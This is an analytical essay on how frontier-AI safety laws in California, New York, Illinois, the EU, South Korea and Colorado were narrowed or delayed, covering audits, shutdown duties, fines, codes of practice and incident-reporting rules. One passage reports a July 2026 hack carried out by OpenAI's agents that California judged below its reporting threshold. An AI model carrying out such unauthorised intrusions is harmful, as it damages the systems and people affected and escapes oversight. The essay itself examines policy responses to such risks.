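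Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. In its letter to the committee, the company praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year and said it would formalise what many frontier developers already did. The industry split publicly over a bill that had already lost its most demanding provisions, so Anthropic's endorsement is not evidence that it would have defended the audit.

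SB 53 never included the shutdown duty. CSIS did not find it in any of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, so opponents only had to defeat it once.

### New York moved towards California's version

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's September cuts. Governor Hochul did not sign it until December. By then SB 53 was law, and she could point to it as a milder model. The table compares the June text with the law as amended in March 2026.

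| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Amended law | Evidence about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Based on computing costs of $100 million, with a lower threshold for some smaller models | Main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Same figure as California |
| Unsafe models | Ban on release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Fits Hochul's complaint about unspecific duties |
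| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | First figure matches California |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors, according to the California committee | No protection | CSIS reports the removal but gives no requester |
| Audit | Sources conflict | No mandatory audit | CSIS reports fierce opposition |
| Casualty threshold | 100 people | More than 50 people | Same figure as California; stricter than before |
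| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | A law firm presents it as time to prepare |

The lower threshold applied to distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. Legislators had probably added it after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap but capable distilled model in January 2025. CSIS points out that a small model could be just as dangerous if its developer used another technique, and thinks legislators removed the clause partly for that reason. If so, the removal corrected a technical flaw as well as narrowing the bill's scope.

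It is less clear when New York dropped its audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) claims that New York initially passed the requirement and then "quietly stripped" it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. CSIS says only that the audit was in the initial version of the bill and absent from the signed text. California's Assembly committee compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act in September 2025 and listed no audit among New York's duties, although it had just discussed the loss of California's own. This suggests that New York's legislators may have dropped the audit before the June vote, in which case Hochul's later negotiations were not the cause.

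Neither CSIS nor the NYU centre attributes individual changes to particular companies, so it is impossible to say exactly which changes came from Hochul and which from the industry. The revenue threshold, the first-offence fine and the casualty figure all match SB 53, so alignment with California is the most likely common cause. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) compared the two states' bills in October, while Hochul was still deciding.

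A concession in one state can therefore spread to others. Once California had set its maximum fine at $1 million, companies could say that a higher fine in New York departed from an existing standard, even though opponents had helped lower California's figure. But Hochul did not copy all of California's terms, and New York's reporting deadline and fines for repeat violations remain stricter.

### How Illinois kept the audit

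Illinois used the same template and added an audit requirement. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 on 21 May 2026 and cleared the legislature on 29 May, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives the House vote as 110–0. Both majorities were well above the three fifths needed to override a veto, so opponents could not have stopped the bill by persuading Governor Pritzker alone.

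OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support, according to a Capitol News Illinois article carried by CNHI. Opposition came mainly from associations. TechNet argued that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained about the cost of audits, and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the audits.

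The cost argument was weak, because the audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Jeremy Kudon, the network's director, replied that this threshold would catch more companies as the industry grew. It may well do so, but a company with that much revenue can afford lawyers. TechNet's objection was more serious. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, made the same point when he said nothing in the original bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor.

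The sponsors responded with amendments in the week of the Senate vote that specified who could conduct an audit, what it had to include and how auditors should protect confidential information. The amendments also moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the law created no civil liability. In return, the state gained some new requirements for safety frameworks, along with disclosure statements and fees from large developers.

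CNHI reports that these amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the state emergency agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. It doesn't say who requested the delay. Several of those asking for changes supported the bill, so the concessions can't all be attributed to its opponents. The clearer rules for auditors may have strengthened the bill, since a company could otherwise have hired an unqualified auditor.

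Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That is two years before California's abandoned audit would have started. Illinois also requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of internal whistleblower reports.

But the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons, but almost any behaviour would satisfy a promise to "consider appropriate testing". The audit could therefore encourage developers to write vaguer commitments, unless customers or officials penalise them for it. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked compliance with duties that the state had set, including the shutdown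 capability.

The most obvious of several plausible reasons the audit survived in Illinois is that two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the bill, so legislators could not easily dismiss the audit as unworkable for the companies that would have to pay for it. The associations were united against the audit, but that evidently mattered less than the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined them.

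OpenAI also had a strategic reason to accept SB 315. On 2 June, four days after the bill passed, it proposed a federal law that would adopt the main state requirements and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism". OpenAI might accept an audit in exchange for a single national rule that ended further state legislation.

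Concern about AI risks had also grown. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could find software vulnerabilities. Secure AI's policy director then told Illinois legislators that three leading companies had reported, in their own evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. SB 315 had nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans, despite President Trump's opposition to state AI laws (Fortune, 2026). Because developer support and public concern coincided, the Illinois case alone cannot show which one kept the audit requirement in the bill.

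### The three states compared

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto players | Two chambers and the governor | Two chambers and the governor | Two chambers; the majorities were large enough to override the governor |
| Main opponents | 2024: OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors and associations. 2025: Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and associations | Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance; other companies' private requests are unclear | TechNet, Chamber of Progress and American Innovators Network |
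| Their cohesion | High on the 2024 veto. In 2025 most preferred federal rules, but some associations would have accepted an amended bill | Unclear | High on the audit, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill |
| What was dropped | Shutdown duty, release ban, audit, large fines and protection for contractors | Release ban, audit, large fines, whistleblower protection and distillation clause | Original 2027 deadline for the main duties |
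| What survived | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and employee protections | Safety frameworks and faster incident reports | California's main duties, plus a yearly audit and stronger whistleblower procedures |

Requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports survived in all three states, while large fines and outside audits survived much less often. This fits the prediction that a duty is more likely to survive if companies already do what it requires, but legislators may also have considered disclosure the most sensible place to start.

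### Did the cuts make passage possible?

The case for compromise is that a modest law does more than a vetoed bill, and it is strongest for the shutdown duty and the release ban. Newsom vetoed a bill that contained both and signed one that contained neither, and no state has enacted either since. Similarly, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that SB 315 reflected what lawmakers believed was politically achievable.

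It is less clear that California had to give up its audit. In July the privacy committee had unanimously approved the bill with the audit in it, and Newsom's own experts favoured independent evaluation. The state Senate's 37–0 vote is less relevant because it came before Wiener added the main disclosure duties. Newsom might still have vetoed a bill with an audit, and after losing SB 1047, Wiener had good reason not to risk it. In September 2025 he also lacked the developer support that Edly-Allen had in Illinois eight months later.

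Defenders of the milder laws argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that SB 53 produces evidence that policymakers can use to write better rules later. These are good arguments against fixing a particular test or shutdown method in a statute, but much weaker arguments against requiring an audit. An audit can check a developer's own commitments without prescribing any technical method, and it would also produce evidence.

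The claim that the cuts left the laws too weak is most persuasive for reporting and verification. California narrowed its definition of an incident in September 2025, and the state later said the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold. The earlier wording may not have covered the hack either. The lack of an audit is a more general problem, because an official who relies on a company's own account may never learn that the company broke its framework.

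California dealt with part of this problem in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, but developers still do not have to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Mandatory registration for auditors was due to start in 2029, but Newsom has ordered officials to speed up parts of the schedule. Illinois will require audits from 2028, before the profession has settled standards, which is close to what TechNet warned about.

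Newsom now seems to think that SB 53 is insufficient. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that he asked for recommendations on external evaluators, independent verification of safety frameworks, a shutdown requirement and wider incident reporting. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that included audit and shutdown duties. His change of position weakens the claim that those duties were unsuitable in principle, though it does not prove that the veto was a mistake, since he had much less evidence of dangerous behaviour in 2024.

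Iwry's larger concern was that modest standards might become permanent. New York cut its fines to roughly California's level, which supports his concern, but Illinois used the same template as a base for a stricter law. Which outcome follows may depend on whether large developers want the next state to match the existing rules exactly or will accept additions.

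## Why the EU delayed some AI duties and kept others on schedule

California, New York and Illinois are hard to compare because each state had its own governor and its own mix of opponents. The EU allows a closer comparison because the same legislators decided differently about two parts of one law, the AI Act. Its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. So was the European Commission's power to fine companies that provide general-purpose models. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months and kept the fining power on schedule.

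The high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, not on the model it runs on. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, so an AI safety component in a lift or a medical device can also count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start of the Annex I duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

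The general-purpose AI duties concern the models themselves and were already in force. The fining power took effect on schedule, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### How the postponement came about

In July 2025, European executives called for a two-year pause on both sets of duties. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) puts their number at 46, including some from Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz. Pinsent Masons quotes their complaint that standards and guidelines were still being developed and that the code of practice for GPAI models had not yet appeared.

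The Commission refused industry's appeal for a pause, as The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported, and the duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models started that August. But it left open a later pause. It was unwilling to grant a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause implementation if standards were not ready, according to RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*.

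In autumn 2025 the German government then sent Brussels ten pages of requested changes to EU digital law. Some were far larger than usual for such a revision, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025) reported that French and German ministers backed a delay to the AI Act at a Berlin summit in November. Some members of the European Parliament worried that reopening the Act would invite much wider cuts.

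On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI. Virkkunen told reporters that the proposal was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Commission blamed the lack of standards and the late appointment of national authorities and of the bodies that certify products. It wanted the duties to start some months after it had confirmed that standards were available, by 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council of Ministers made those two deadlines the fixed start dates.

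Both institutions had adopted positions with these dates by the start of April 2026, according to *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). They therefore hardly disagreed about the delay. The difficult part of the negotiation was deciding which products the Act should cover.

### The German push to exempt industrial AI

Chancellor Friedrich Merz made the German demand publicly at the Hanover industrial fair on 19 April 2026. According to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026), he said industrial AI needed more regulatory freedom than consumer AI, and promised to reduce the burden and, where possible, "to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket".

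heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reports that the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, also sought to remove most industrial AI from the Act, including AI in medical technology and mechanical engineering. The group argued that companies such as Siemens and Bosch already had to follow strict product laws and would face two sets of rules for one machine.

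Merz's governing coalition was divided over the proposed changes. CADE Project's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* describes a letter in which lawmakers from the Social Democrats, his coalition partner, urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose them. The Greens, the Social Democrats in Parliament and several member states also resisted the exemption. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the industrial rules, and the April talks then failed.

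Two weeks later, the member states gave up part of this position. After nine hours of talks on 7 May, the negotiators agreed to take machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk regime but keep medical devices, toys and lifts in it. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) describes the machinery exemption as a concession to business pressure. The exemption is limited, because the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery law and apply them by 2 August 2028. Whether the exemption weakens the rules for machines will depend on how those requirements are written.

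The deadline probably helped the side that wanted the exemption. Newman (2026), in *AI developers, users see EU agreement on AI Act changes*, notes that lawmakers were under pressure to finish before 2 August. If they had missed that date, the Annex III duties would have applied immediately to banks, employers and public agencies, while manufacturers of products under Annex I would still have had another year. A failed round of talks would therefore have been less of a problem for politicians who cared mainly about industrial AI than for those who cared mainly about hiring or credit. This is an inference from the timetable, and the Council may have had other reasons to compromise.

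It also matters that other governments shared Germany's concern about machinery. In February, ten governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, had asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlapped with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. This was less than asking for an exemption, but machinery, the product that left the high-risk regime, was the one on which Merz had the most support from other governments. His broader demand to exempt industrial AI failed.

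The remaining steps went quickly. Ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament voted in June and the Council adopted the text on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The regulation came into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators had separated the AI amendments from a larger package on data and privacy law to meet the deadline. The rest of the package had no such deadline and was still under negotiation.

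### How the two sets of duties compare

| | High-risk duties | GPAI duties and fining power |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears them | Companies and public bodies in many sectors that build or use AI | Model developers; about 18 models reached the threshold for the heaviest duties in May 2026 |
| Spread across member states | Affected organisations in every member state | Mostly American companies, with a few European ones such as Mistral |
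| Cohesion of opponents | High on a later date, low on exempting industrial AI | Low: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, but Meta refused |
| Veto players | Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, acting on a Commission proposal | The same |
| Default on 2 August 2026 | Duties start without standards and with some national authorities missing | The Commission can fine breaches of duties that are already a year old |
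| Result | Delay of 12 or 16 months; machinery moved to separate rules | No delay |

The same veto players were involved in both cases, so their number cannot explain the different results. The number of signatories to the July 2025 letter cannot explain them either, because the signatories asked for both pauses and got only one. Most of them ran companies that use AI in aircraft, cars or factory equipment, and only a few ran developers of general-purpose models, such as Mistral. Governments of countries with large manufacturing industries then kept pressing for the delay that helped those industries.

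This fits the earlier prediction that rules on businesses that use AI would be delayed more than rules on developers alone. Rules on hiring tools and medical devices affect employers in every member state, so all 27 governments will have heard from domestic companies. OpenAI and Google have offices in Europe, but few European governments would consider either a national champion.

GPAI rules once faced opposition from governments. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2023, Germany, France and Italy unexpectedly rejected binding duties on foundation models (an earlier name for general-purpose models) and proposed self-regulation. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, but a blocking minority in the Council normally needs a fourth government. The final Act still contained binding duties on these models. By February 2026, the same three governments were among the ten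 asking for help with machinery and deadlines.

The evidence on cohesion also supports the theory fairly well. Companies and governments that wanted a later date got everything they asked for in the autumn of 2025. The demand to exempt industrial AI divided them, and they got much less. heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reports that even the TÜV Association, which represents German inspection and certification companies, advised against splitting the rules by sector because this would create gaps and a new patchwork. Its members may also have expected to earn money from testing high-risk AI.

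But the GPAI duties were also easier to keep because they had been in force for three months when the Commission made its proposal. Suspending them would have meant cancelling duties that companies were already meeting, whereas the high-risk duties had never applied. The Commission's fining power is a fairer comparison with the high-risk duties because it had not started either. The Commission had little reason to propose postponing its own power. Parliament and the Council could have added a postponement to the bill, but did not.

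American pressure may even have protected the GPAI rules. US Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation in February 2025, according to The Star. Most of the companies that the Commission could fine were American, so delaying the rules for them would have looked like giving in to Washington. The May deal did not delay those rules, yet critics still said it showed Europe caving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters. The EU could more easily defend help for German machine builders as industrial policy.

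### Were unfinished standards the real reason?

The official explanation for the delay is a lack of harmonised standards, not lobbying. These technical documents translate broad legal duties into specific steps. If the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the company meets the duty unless they can show otherwise. Without standards, a company has to decide for itself what counts as adequate data quality or human oversight, and it may find out years later that a regulator disagrees.

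These standards were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025, three months before the executives' letter. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considers the postponement inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the August 2026 deadline.

Late national authorities made this worse. If each of the 27 governments had a 95% chance of setting up its authority on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 27 would do so would be about 25%. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a law can start with two or three authorities missing, but it shows why the high-risk duties were more likely to be late than the GPAI duties, even without opposition. The high-risk duties needed far more people to finish their work first, while the GPAI duties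 depend mainly on one regulator, the Commission's AI Office, and on a code of practice that was ready a few weeks before they started.

The need for standards and the number of opponents could each explain why the EU delayed the high-risk duties and kept others on schedule. High-risk duties cover many industries, so they need many standards and authorities and have many opponents in many countries. The dates alone cannot show which of these caused the delay.

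Missing standards don't explain other parts of the Omnibus. Moving machinery to a separate law doesn't help finish a standard, and toys and medical devices also lacked standards but stayed in the AI Act. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or to improve performance usually falls outside it. They softened the duty on AI literacy too, which had applied since February 2025 and required no technical standard. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support their learning. The European Union justifies this change by citing stakeholders' experience and the burden on smaller companies.

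The fixed dates also delay the duties longer than the standards required. Even if CEN and CENELEC had everything ready by March 2027, providers of hiring systems would still have nine months before the duties applied in December. Under the Commission's original version, the duties could have started earlier. But the fixed dates help supporters of the law, because the duties will start even if a standard is unfinished, so companies can no longer gain time by holding it up.

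Lobbying may have delayed the standards. Companies had the opportunity, since European standards committees rely heavily on experts employed by companies, but their motives were mixed. A company that expects to comply wants a standard soon, while one that hopes to avoid the duty benefits from delay.

The available lobbying figures do not show whether companies stalled the standards. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in which 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. A campaigner from Corporate Europe Observatory also described one consultation with 11 or 12 participants, only one of them from civil society. This is evidence that business had more access to the Commission while it was preparing the Omnibus, but the standards had already missed their deadline by then. Showing that companies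 caused the delay would require evidence from the standards committees, such as experts repeatedly blocking drafts that the others were ready to accept. Without such evidence, it is more likely that the work was slow for ordinary reasons and that opponents took advantage of the delay. Governments also helped create an excuse for postponement by appointing their own authorities late.

The delay may not end the dispute. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it only gave the EU more time and did not solve the real problem, excessive demands on high-risk systems. If she is right, companies will make the same complaints in 2027. Digital Watch expects the Digital Fitness Check, a planned review of EU technology law, to encourage further cuts. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

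### How a delay can become permanent

The 16-month delay may matter less than the AI Act's exemption for older systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Postponing the start date therefore extends this exemption to every high-risk system launched in the meantime.

The Omnibus also specifies that the exemption covers a whole type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares that such a system might stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now had a reason to bring their riskiest systems to market early, since those carry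 the most duties.

The exemption's effect will vary by product. A recruitment system built on a language model will probably need a newer model within a year or two, and the exemption ends if officials treat that as a significant change. A lift's control system might keep the same design for decades. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For all other systems, the Omnibus can narrow what the rules cover as well as postpone them.

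### What changed for general-purpose models

The Omnibus left the main GPAI duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act unchanged, including the duties to evaluate the most capable models and reduce their risks. But it made two small concessions to model developers.

The clearer one is a grace period for marking AI-generated content. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, but those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months, until 2 December 2026. This transparency duty applies to systems such as chatbots and image generators and is separate from the safety duties on models, though many of the same companies benefit from the delay.

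Legislators also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. They reasoned that such codes have limited legal effect and that formal approval was unnecessary. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the legal duties and publish its conclusion. The change slightly weakens the Commission's position, because it now has one fewer way to give a voluntary code more force.

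The original AI Act already gave a longer grace period to providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, who have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not extend that deadline.

In other respects the rules for large developers became stricter, even though the law was supposed to reduce burdens. The AI Office gained sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Some developers may welcome this, since one regulator is easier to deal with than 27. But the Office can demand information, carry out inspections and fine a company for each day it disobeys an order.

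The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Reuters links this ban to images produced by xAI's Grok chatbot. Public anger evidently led legislators to add a prohibition even while they were cutting other duties at the request of business.

### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea delayed penalties instead of duties. Its AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It regulates high-impact uses of AI and imposes safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The science ministry announced that it would not impose fines until at least January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so the grace period saves a large developer very little money.

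The Korean ministry could grant a grace period without asking the legislature to change the statute. The EU needed Parliament and the Council to agree to postpone its high-risk duties, and the negotiations gave each side a chance to demand something else. Veto player theory predicts this difference. But the Korean grace period covers both high-impact uses and large models, so it provides little evidence on whether opponents of one kind of rule are more effective than opponents of another.

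Colorado's AI Act aims to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before its planned start on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025 they could not agree on a rewrite, so they moved the start to 30 June 2026. In March 2026 a working group that Polis had convened proposed replacing the law with a narrower one that would start in January 2027.

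Colorado's law is much closer to the EU's high-risk duties than to frontier rules, since it affects employers, lenders and landlords as well as technology companies. It does not target frontier models, so it is not a direct test of what happens to frontier rules. The affected groups disagreed about who should be liable when an AI system discriminates, and a later date was the only change that enough legislators would accept. Opponents who are too divided to agree on a weaker law can apparently still get a delay, which is evidence against the idea that they must ask for the same thing to succeed.

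## Who writes the detail after a law is passed

EU legislators kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, which settled when developers had to comply but left open exactly what they had to do. CSIS points out that the AI Act states the duties for the most capable models, such as evaluating them and reducing their risks, only in broad terms and specifies no compliance measures.

Most of the people who decide what a law requires in practice are not legislators. They write the codes, guidance, technical standards and reporting forms that fill in its detail. If a statute requires a developer to evaluate a model, for example, two employees running a public test over a weekend might satisfy its wording, and so might an outside team spending two months trying to make the model help with a biological weapon. These evaluations differ greatly in cost and in what they would reveal.

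Developers have an advantage at this stage because they know how their models and tests work. Suppose an official proposes six weeks of testing for every new model, and a developer replies that this would delay each release by four months because failed tests have to be repeated. The claim may be true, but the official probably can't check it without the developer's records. Few voters follow such questions, so if Culpepper is right about quiet politics, expertise should count for more here than it did when legislators voted on the law.

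### The EU's Code of Practice

In the EU, most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. A developer that refuses to sign it must show in another way that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

CSIS attributes the Act's broad wording to the newness of the technology, which made legislators prefer a flexible arrangement. But it also reports that negotiators, particularly those from national governments, were reluctant from the start to impose any duties on these developers. Veto player theory predicts vague wording where the players disagree, so both newness and disagreement could explain the wording.

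The EU's code adds specific deadlines for reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Whoever revises the code could change these deadlines without amending the Act. California's legislature put its deadlines in the statute, so opponents would need a new law to lengthen them.

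Outside evaluation caused one of the sharpest disputes. The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model. The final code requires an outside evaluator unless the model is similar to another that counts as safe or the developer can't find adequate experts. Companies complained that the clause went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

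According to CSIS, the final clause on outside evaluation is somewhat narrower than the original. It still goes beyond the Act, which requires no outside evaluation, and the experts who wrote the code went further on this point than legislators in California or New York did.

How much the clause achieves will depend on its two exceptions. Some allowance for a shortage of testers is reasonable if only a handful of teams in the world can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, because they can't examine every model at once. But the developer sets the fee, the deadline and the access, so a company that offers ten days and a heavily restricted version of its model may well find no qualified team willing to do the work.

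Under the exception for similar models, each new model might qualify by closely resembling the one before it, yet after five releases the newest could be far more capable than the last one an outsider examined. The European Commission's AI Office could prevent this by insisting on a comparison with a model that outsiders have tested.

All the main frontier developers except Meta signed the safety and security chapter, and so accepted the outside evaluation that the industry had objected to. The exceptions may have made the clause tolerable, or it may always have been less burdensome than companies claimed.

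CSIS names Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among those advising regulators in both Europe and the United States, but adds that many of the same civil-society organisations worked on both the code and the American state bills. Some of these organisations shared philanthropic funders. Bengio had publicly supported SB 1047. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and vice chair of the code's transparency working group, also co-wrote the California report that shaped SB 53. Officials could get technical advice from outside the companies, but it came from a fairly small group of people. Opponents of regulation could object to that, just as campaigners could object to the companies' access.

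The code's safety measures also largely matched the frameworks developers had already published, according to a 2025 comparison by University of Oxford researchers that CSIS cites. Companies may have persuaded the drafters to ask for little that was new, but it is equally possible that everyone had read the same research on managing these risks. Even a code that only repeats companies' promises has some value, because several developers had published such promises without reporting much of the testing they implied.

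### California's forms and definitions

California's legislature wrote more detail into SB 53 than the EU wrote into its Act, but still left gaps. Developers had to report critical safety incidents from 1 January 2026, but early that year the state's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system. Its website gave contact details for sending reports in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

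Mondaq also advises company lawyers to define terms that the statute leaves undefined, such as "discover", which matters because a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Suppose a monitoring system flags unusual activity on 1 March, engineers confirm on 20 March that a model caused it, and the company's lawyers decide on 5 April that it meets the legal definition. The deadline could be 16 March, 4 April or 20 April, depending on which event counts as discovery. Until an official or a court settles the question, each company will decide for itself, and most will have good reason to prefer the latest date.

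Large developers must also send the Office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If a developer proposed one summary a year, Office staff would have to decide whether that was reasonable when a company may release several models in that time.

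Outsiders will struggle to find out how officials answer such questions. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law. The exemption makes sense because companies may be more candid in private and a public report could help an attacker. But if the Office quietly accepts one company's narrow reading of "discover", competitors and journalists may never learn of it, and that reading could become normal practice.

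The Office must also let members of the public report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. This gives it a source of information that developers don't control, provided someone can pick out the rare serious report from many trivial complaints. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that early choices will shape California's approach for years, including how to sort incoming information, which companies the law should cover, and how much detail a safety framework should contain.

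The level of detail may be the most important of these because SB 53 relies heavily on each company's own framework. As with the Illinois audit, a specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to publish less.

Officials could counter this by publishing an example of an adequate framework, or by asking a company with a vague framework why its competitors can be specific. Very detailed frameworks also have drawbacks. They go out of date quickly, and attackers may learn from them which tests a model has to pass. A sensible compromise would be to publish the thresholds and the decision procedure and keep the exact test questions private. Developers may already redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

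The pool of experts is also small, as the career moves of people who worked on Carnegie's report show. Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's working group, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. Two other writers went to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Carnegie discloses all of this and states that each did the work before moving. These moves don't prove that anybody softened a recommendation. But advisers who might later want a job at a developer have a reason not to offend it, and the state can hardly avoid relying on them if it wants advice from people who understand the technology.

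California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in the state's law, whereas New York's new office can adopt regulations itself. If that office defined when a company counts as having discovered an incident, the definition could bind every large developer in the state. Opponents and supporters of a strict reading would then have only one agency to persuade.

### How SB 813 lost its state-written standards

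As it stood in January 2026, California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have given the state the job of writing standards and created an AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the instructions for the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. They also clarified that no company has to hire an auditor. The Senate approved the amended bill 37–0 six days later, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September together with AB 1405, a companion law on auditors.

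Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law will have to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813 adds an optional higher tier, in which the agency recognises some auditors as "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risk.

Without state standards, these auditors have less to measure a company against. They examine the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under SB 53, as in Illinois, this will often mean checking the company against its own framework.

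The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the remaining choices to several groups. Auditors who apply for recognition propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency decides which applicants qualify, and working groups help it identify standards and develop its criteria. The working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency should also consult others "as appropriate", including consumer groups, unions, civil-society organisations, developers, auditors and universities. The text therefore guarantees places in the working groups to developers' engineers but not to consumer groups or unions.

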